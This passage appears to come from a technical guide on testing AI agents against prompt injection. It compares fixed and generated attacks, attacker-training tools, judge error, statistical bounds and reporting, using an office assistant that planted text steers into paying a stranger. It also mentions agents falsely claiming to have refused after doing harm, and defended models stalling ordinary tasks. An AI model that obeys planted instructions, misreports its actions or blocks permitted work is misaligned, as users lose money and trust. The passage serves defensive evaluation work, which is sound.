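Fixed suites have a well-known version of this problem, because a defence can learn to recognise their text. PIGuard, for example, stopped AgentDojo's fixed attack but not all of AutoDojo's rewritten versions. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the team behind ASPIRE) looked for the same pattern across a range of defences. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack against each defence had an average ASR of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

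However, the fixed attacks ran on 420 scenarios, while the adaptive attacks ran on only 40 that the researchers had selected for being vulnerable. Some of the 20-point gap on Qwen3-4B is therefore probably because those 40 scenarios were easier to attack.

Training on generated attacks does not necessarily solve the problem, because a generator can also produce attacks that resemble each other. He, Wang and colleagues used RL-Hammer, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successful attacks. Once the model found a wording that worked, it kept producing similar ones, and its attacks clustered around two known templates. The researchers added these attacks to a set of fixed ones and trained Qwen3-4B to resist them all. The attack success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7% on a family of attacks that was not in the training data.

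The training still helped overall. Average ASR on unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the ASR of an adaptive attack fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. Because the comparison is between the model before and after all of this training, it can't show how much of the increase on the unseen family came from the clustered attacks.

A later experiment by researchers at the same universities suggests that the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of their value for training. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team compared RL-Hammer with another attack tool, PISmith.

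| Attack tool | Practice tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | Worst ASR after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

The last column shows results for three attacks the model had not seen in training. PISmith found more attacks but produced the weaker defence, with 19 hijacked tasks compared with 11. That is out of only 40 tasks, but the same pattern appeared in three of the team's four setups.

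Both tools encouraged variety but measured it by wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A count of techniques, like the one used to evaluate AutoPI, would be harder to satisfy this way. He, Wang and colleagues instead had a language model describe the strategy behind each attack, and rewarded the attacking model for strategies that its earlier strategies did not explain well. They trained a new defence on the attacks from each stage of the search and tested it on another unseen family. From the first stage to the last, ASR rose from 20% to 25% without the reward and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The rewarded attacks began as much worse training data, so their final advantage was only five percentage points.

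OpenAI saw similar behaviour while developing an automated attacker, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red*. OpenAI trained the attacker and a defending model against each other, rewarding the attacker for successful attacks and the defender for resisting them and finishing its task. With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies.

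The solution was to train the attacker against many defenders, especially ones that were good at resisting different kinds of attack. No single trick worked on all of them, so the attacker had to look for each model's weaknesses. In one experiment with nine defenders, Wallace and colleagues tried attacks that had worked on one model against the other eight, and the attacks often failed.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in scenarios based on an outside competition, fewer than 4% of its attacks succeeded, but the model had been trained on attacks from this same attacker. A more independent test used attacks that people had written for the competition, and none of them worked. These attacks were fixed, so the result doesn't show what people could achieve by revising them against GPT-5.6.

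A builder who never trains a model can make the same mistake. Each time the generator breaks the office assistant, the builder might add a line to the system prompt warning about that kind of message. The generator's attacks can all look different while relying on the same trick, which makes the repetition harder to see than in a fixed suite, where the text is identical.

To check whether fixes work only against the generator used to develop them, the builder should keep a second source of attacks that nobody uses to develop fixes. It could be another generator with a different attacking model, or a person. If fixes reduce the attack success rate from 30% to 3% against the original generator but only from 30% to 25% against the second source, the fixes mostly work against the kinds of attacks the original generator tends to produce.

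### When a close fit is useful

One could reply that tests of a particular deployment are supposed to be specialised. The office assistant's builder doesn't need attacks that would also work on an AI travel agent. OpenAI's experiment with nine defenders supports this view, because some attacks that broke one model would have looked useless on another, and a collection limited to attacks that work everywhere would omit them.

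This is a good argument for writing specialised attacks if the declaration is accurate and the builder tests the configuration people will use. Any successful attack then reveals a real fault, however narrow. But the argument doesn't justify treating a low attack success rate as evidence of general security, especially after many rounds of fixes based on the same generator, because a real attacker can use other methods.

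The risk of overfitting also depends on the kind of fix. A system prompt that warns about suspicious bills in invitations is much more likely to overfit the generator's examples than a rule in the payment software that rejects every payee the employee hasn't approved. The rule doesn't depend on recognising an attack's wording.

### Hiding a tool from the generator

Developers can check whether fixes generalise by testing them on attacks and data that weren't used to develop them. While training GPT-5.6, OpenAI held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the entire area of agentic coding. Wallace and colleagues report that robustness on the held-back attacks, datasets and areas rose above 50%, reaching as high as 89%.

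The office assistant's builder can do this on a smaller scale by hiding the pay invoice tool from the generator.

1. Remove the tool from the list the generator receives, along with any mention of payments in the system prompt it reads. The assistant itself keeps the tool. Nine of the twelve routes remain visible.
2. Have someone who won't work on the fixes write ten attacks for each of the three hidden routes, from email, calendar and web page to pay invoice. Run them on the original assistant and save the results.
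3. Let the generator write ten attacks for each visible route, and use the results to improve the assistant.
4. Attack all twelve routes again, with the same number of attempts and the same opportunity to revise as before.

The possible results might look like this.

| Successful attacks | Original assistant | Fixes that generalise | Fixes that fit the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine visible routes, 90 tests | 36 | 4 | 4 |
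| Three hidden routes, 30 tests | 12 | 2 | 11 |

Only the hidden routes distinguish the two cases, because the visible ones look equally secure in both. The builder also needs results from the original assistant, since the payment attacks might have been weak from the start. For example, SIRAJ's trained attacker did worse on tools absent from its training. With only 30 tests, a difference of two or three successes could easily be due to chance. The builder can repeat the procedure with another harmful tool hidden, or hide the read calendar tool to test whether fixes carry over to a new source of malicious content.

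The builder has to remove payment calls from the assistant trajectories that the generator receives as feedback, because those calls would reveal the hidden tool. The builder should still keep a private record of them. If the generator's attacks cause payments without this information, they might also uncover a tool that someone forgot to declare. If the attacks never cause payments, the builder can't rely on the generator to find an undeclared tool and will have to look for one in the code or live traffic.

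## Splitting a test budget and reporting the result

Before splitting a budget between fixed and generated tests, a builder needs to know whether a recorded success is real. This is harder to tell for generated tests because each one needs a new success check.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

A check can use the simulated accounts after the run, the tool calls during the run, or the whole trajectory. Suppose the attacker wants the office assistant to pay a stranger.

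| Check | What counts as a success | Possible false alarm | Possible miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | The ledger shows a payment to the stranger | The user's own task called for that payment | The money went to a second account the check doesn't know about |
| Tool-call rule | The assistant called pay invoice with the stranger's details | The call failed or an approval step stopped it | The assistant used another tool to the same end |
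| Model judge | A language model reads the trajectory and decides that the attack worked | The assistant only discussed paying | The payment was one step in a long run |

*AgentAuditor* (2025) criticises the AgentSecurityBench benchmark for relying only on whether the agent called the tools the attacker specified, because this rule cannot detect risks that build up over several steps.

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, use the sources of evidence in a fixed order. For each generated test, a language model writes a short program that determines the outcome from the state of the accounts if that is enough, and otherwise from the tool calls. The program uses the agent's reply only if the reply is itself the harm, such as a disclosed password. The state comes first because a tool call may have no effect, and the reply comes last because an agent may claim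 to have refused after doing the damage. ASPIRE's rules similarly require both a suitable call and its effect.

In their system, the attacking model first reports whether its attack succeeded. A claimed success counts only if the program confirms it, and the program never runs after a reported failure. This keeps false claims of success from inflating the score, but it can miss attacks that worked when the model reported failure. For the office assistant, a ledger check uses almost none of the test budget, so the builder should run it after every test.

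Feng and colleagues also ran a harmless version of each test, in which the program checks whether the agent completed the user's task. Agents passed 70.5% of these. Some failures came from the agents and some from crashes, but others may have come from faulty starting data or a faulty check. The paper gives no error rate for the checks, so their accuracy is uncertain. Its attack success rate of 93.9% is also poor evidence of how often planted text alone succeeds, because the attacker controlled the user's messages as well as some tool results.

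A program can't detect some harms, such as a misleading summary of an email, so a model has to judge them. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) uses both methods. In 50 tasks, the attack succeeds if the agent clicks inside a planted pop-up, which a program can check from the coordinates. GPT-4o judges the other 250 tasks. Human experts also labelled those tasks for two of the agents so that the researchers could compare their verdicts with GPT-4o's in each category.

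Planted text can also fool a judge, so *Risky-Bench* (2026) instructs its judge to treat any system notifications or administrator requirements in the tool results as forgeries, and to count it as a failure if the agent obeys them.

### How judge errors change the score

Model judges can agree well with people. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a model judge and human experts disagreed on at most two of 40 runs for each model. In another, with 25 cases per model, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 and 0.82.

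Even two errors in 40 can be too many when attacks rarely succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

expected reported ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Suppose attacks on the office assistant succeed 2% of the time, and the judge marks 95% of successes and 3% of failures as successes. The expected reported rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% = 4.8%, more than twice the true rate. If no attacks worked, the expected reported rate would still be 3%.

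A builder who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, (4.84 − 3) / (95 − 3) gives back the 2%. But the judge's error rates can differ between agents. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems, so one scores 46% and the other 60%. They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each target and each attack method.

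False alarms also accumulate when a tester stops at the first recorded success. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 50 independent attempts on a perfectly secure assistant would produce at least one false success 78% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in jailbreak research. It compared four model judges with 6,642 human labels of chat responses. In one comparison, an attack that samples many responses had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

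The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than a coin flip. It would probably be higher in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. Judging whether text is harmful may also be harder than judging whether an agent made a payment. But for several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, which is a warning for anyone planning to use a panel of judges.

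The builder of the office assistant will probably have few recorded successes and can read all of them. Successes wrongly recorded as failures are harder to find. If the builder reads 100 randomly chosen recorded failures and finds none, up to about 3% of the recorded failures could still be successes, or about 18 out of 600.

### What repetition adds

Real successes accumulate the same way false ones do. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. But very different agents can have the same 2% average.

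| How the 2% arises | Scenarios broken within 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 2% chance per attempt | 64% |
| Half have a 4% chance, the rest none | 44% |
| One in ten has a 20% chance, the rest none | 10% |
| One in 50 always breaks, the rest never | 2% |

The average hides these differences because some scenarios are harder than others, which is also why CAISI's rate rose only from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts. Attempts can also be related for other reasons. A filter that blocks a text once will usually block it again. With output randomness set to zero, the assistant may give nearly the same response each time. If the assistant remembers earlier runs, one suspicious invitation could affect how it treats the next.

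*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliable individual attacks are. The researchers generated 384 attacks on a simulated application and ran each one 50 times with identical wording, starting each run with no chat history. Many attacks almost never worked, while others worked fairly often. Running each attack once would have given about the same average success rate but mislabelled many individual attacks, since a weak attack sometimes succeeds and a strong one sometimes fails.

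The researchers then had a language model improve the attack generator using pairs of similarly worded attacks with very different success rates. These pairs helped more than pairs in which one attack had succeeded and the other had failed when each was tried once. GPT-4o was the generator, target and judge throughout, so some of the variation between repeats may have come from the judge.

The experiment took 384 × 50 = 19,200 runs. With a smaller budget, every repeat uses a run that could have tested a different attack. New attacks are better for estimating the average success rate, because repeating one attack only gives more information about that attack. Repeats are worth running when the builder has found an attack that works and wants to know how often it works, or wants to estimate what a persistent attacker could do.

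For the second purpose, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a few tries per request to predict the result of many. It assumes that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The predicted share of requests broken within N attempts is

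ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. With α = 0.1 and β = 4.9, the average is 2% per attempt and the prediction for 50 attempts is 22%. The weak point is the group of scenarios with no successes. Five failures can't distinguish a scenario with a 1% chance from one with no chance at all, but over 50 attempts an attacker would break about 39% of the former and none of the latter.

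### Comparing attackers at equal cost

An attacker that plans carefully may need fewer but more expensive attempts than a simpler one. Suppose a simple attacker costs $0.05 per attempt on the office assistant and succeeds 3% of the time, and a sophisticated one costs $0.50 and succeeds 15% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chances of at least one success are as follows.

| Limit | Simple attacker | Sophisticated attacker |
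|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts each | 26% | 80% |
| $5 each | 95% | 80% |

The sophisticated attacker does better when each gets ten attempts, but a builder with $5 would find more with the simple one. The order changed similarly in Damianakis and Psounis's experiments, where the same amount of computation allowed 32 attempts for PIMiner and 529 for AutoPI's full sweep. On the first attempt, PIMiner broke 31.9% of AgentDojo scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B, three times as many as the generic attack that AutoPI starts with. But within the same computing budget, the version of AutoPI that rewrites the generic attack overtook PIMiner.

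*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports an even larger difference in computation for attacks on chat models. One step of optimizing a prompt could take up to 100 times as much computation as sampling one more response. Attacks that combined fewer optimization steps with more samples often needed much less computation for the same result, and the ranking of the models by robustness changed.

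The cost of an attempt should include the attacking model, the judge, a share of any training, and the agent's own run. The agent can be the expensive part. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the median run used 155,000 input tokens and 11 tool calls, and one run in 20 used more than 789,000 tokens.

Comparing the two methods at an equal number of attempts can still be right when the goal is to estimate the risk from a real attacker. Someone who sends strange invitations to the office assistant may run out of chances long before running out of money. Plotting success rate against number of attempts, and reporting the cost per attempt, lets readers compare the methods at equal attempts or at equal cost.

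### Splitting 600 runs

Suppose the builder can afford 600 runs of the office assistant, and spends 200 on a fixed suite and 400 on generated tests.

The builder draws the 200 fixed tests independently at random from a large suite, and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

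upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 200 tests this gives about 1.5%. The bound covers only the attacks in the suite, on the version of the assistant tested.

Splitting the 400 generated tests evenly over the assistant's twelve routes gives 33 tests per route, with four left over. The builder can run those four on a weakened copy of the assistant that pays any invoice, to confirm that the success check detects a successful attack. If no attack succeeds on a route, the upper bound for that route is 8.7%, again assuming that the tests are independent draws. That assumption holds less well here than for the fixed suite. A generator like SIRAJ's takes its earlier tests as input and is meant to produce something different, so its tests are not independent and the bound is only a rough guide.

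Pooling the 396 tests gives a much smaller bound of about 0.75%, but only on the average success rate across the routes. That average would be nearly the same if one route had a success rate of 9% and the other eleven had a rate of zero. Each of the twelve separate bounds also has a 5% chance of being too low, so the builder would have to raise each to about 15% to have 95% confidence that all twelve hold at once.

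Reducing the bound to 1% would take 299 tests per route, or 3,588 in all. Accepting less certainty where an attack would do less harm would take fewer tests. For example, the three routes that end in a payment could get more tests than the other nine.

| Split | Tests per route | Upper bound if none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, all twelve routes | 33 | 8.7% |
| Unequal, three payment routes | 80 | 3.7% |
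| Unequal, nine other routes | 17 | 16.2% |

A test of whether the assistant resists planted text should count only the runs in which it saw the attack. *APEX-Harm* (2026) records exposure separately, counting an agent as exposed if a tool response contained the requested action and its target, even if the agent ignored them. Text matching settled 1,014 of its 1,440 runs, and a model judge decided the rest. If the assistant opened the invitation in only 23 of 33 runs, the upper bound on the success rate of attacks it reads rises from 8.7% to 12.2%.

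The calculation doesn't work for attacks that the generator revises after seeing the assistant's response. Each revision depends on the one before, so there is no single success probability to estimate. Ten rewordings of a bad idea may be little better than one, and once the generator finds a weakness, it can succeed repeatedly by exploiting it.

The builder can count only whole searches. If 33 runs make up three separate searches, each with a seed and ten revisions, and all three fail, the upper bound on the chance that such a search succeeds is 63%. Three failures are therefore very weak evidence of security.

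Revision is still worth doing because it finds faults that single attempts miss. The builder could first run 20 unrevised tests on each route, then use the other 13 runs to revise the attacks that came closest to succeeding. If all 20 unrevised attacks on a route fail, the upper bound on their success rate is 14%. The builder reports the revised tests separately, as a list of the faults they found.

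### When the attacker finds nothing

A search can also fail because it never gets started. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave the same way whether or not a tool result contains planted instructions. On AgentDojo, the fixed attack's success rate against Gemma-4-12B, an open-weight model, fell from 39.5% to 1.0%. The researchers then tried PISmith, the attack tool that learns from its own successes, on their models and on other defences.

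For most combinations of model and defence, PISmith's reward stayed at zero throughout. Since no attempt succeeded, the rewards gave no information about which attacks were better, and the tool could not improve. Dhouib and colleagues write that a failed optimization run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and they claim robustness only against fixed attacks. In the other team's experiments, the same tool had broken more than two thirds of its practice tasks, so a result of zero may depend heavily on how and where someone uses it.

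The office assistant's builder can check for this problem by running the same attacker on a version without the defence. If the attacker fails there too, but simple fixed attacks succeed, the attacker is at fault. If it succeeds there but fails on the defended version, that is better evidence that the defence works, though a stronger attacker might still get through. The builder can also give the attacker something to learn from by starting it from a seed that sometimes works, or by giving it partial credit for each step of the attack the assistant completes.

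A defence that resists attacks can still disrupt ordinary work. Dhouib and colleagues give examples in which models trained with other defences stopped halfway through harmless tasks. One model had to read a verification code from an email to finish changing a password, but it asked the user for the code instead.

### What to run and when

Fixed and generated tests suit different moments in an agent's development.

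| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| After every change | The fixed suite and all saved findings |
| When the tools or system prompt change | New generated tests, starting with the affected routes |
| When the underlying model changes | The same generated tests, plus a new round of revisions against the new model |
| Before a major release | The hidden-tool check and attacks from a second source |

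When a generated attack succeeds, the builder should confirm it by restoring the accounts to their starting state and rerunning the same text, perhaps 20 times. A confirmed attack then becomes a regression test. Feng and colleagues keep what this requires: the script that sets up the accounts, the attack plan, the complete record of tool calls, and the program that checks the outcome.

One run of a saved attack isn't enough to show that a fix worked. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time has a 70% chance of failing on any single run, even without a fix. In ten independent runs, it would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. The builder should also save a few rewordings of the attack, in case the fix works only on the original text.

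### What a report must state

Someone who reads a success rate for the office assistant needs the following to interpret it.

- **The agent:** the model, system prompt, tool list and defences, with version numbers.
- **The attacker:** what it knew at the start, what it saw after each attempt, and whether it revised its attacks.
- **The count:** the numbers of scenarios and attempts, whether the rate is per test or per scenario, and the value of k.
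- **The success check:** how it decides, how often it was wrong in a sample that people read, and how many runs crashed or never reached the planted text.
- **Coverage:** which routes and techniques the tests tried, including those with no successes.
- **Cost:** the total for each attacker, including training.
- **Ordinary work:** the share of user tasks completed with and without attacks.

The builder should also keep a record of every run. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of ASR were often ambiguous and that the code for calculating it was often missing. They warn that it is often impossible to correct an unfair comparison afterwards without detailed logs.
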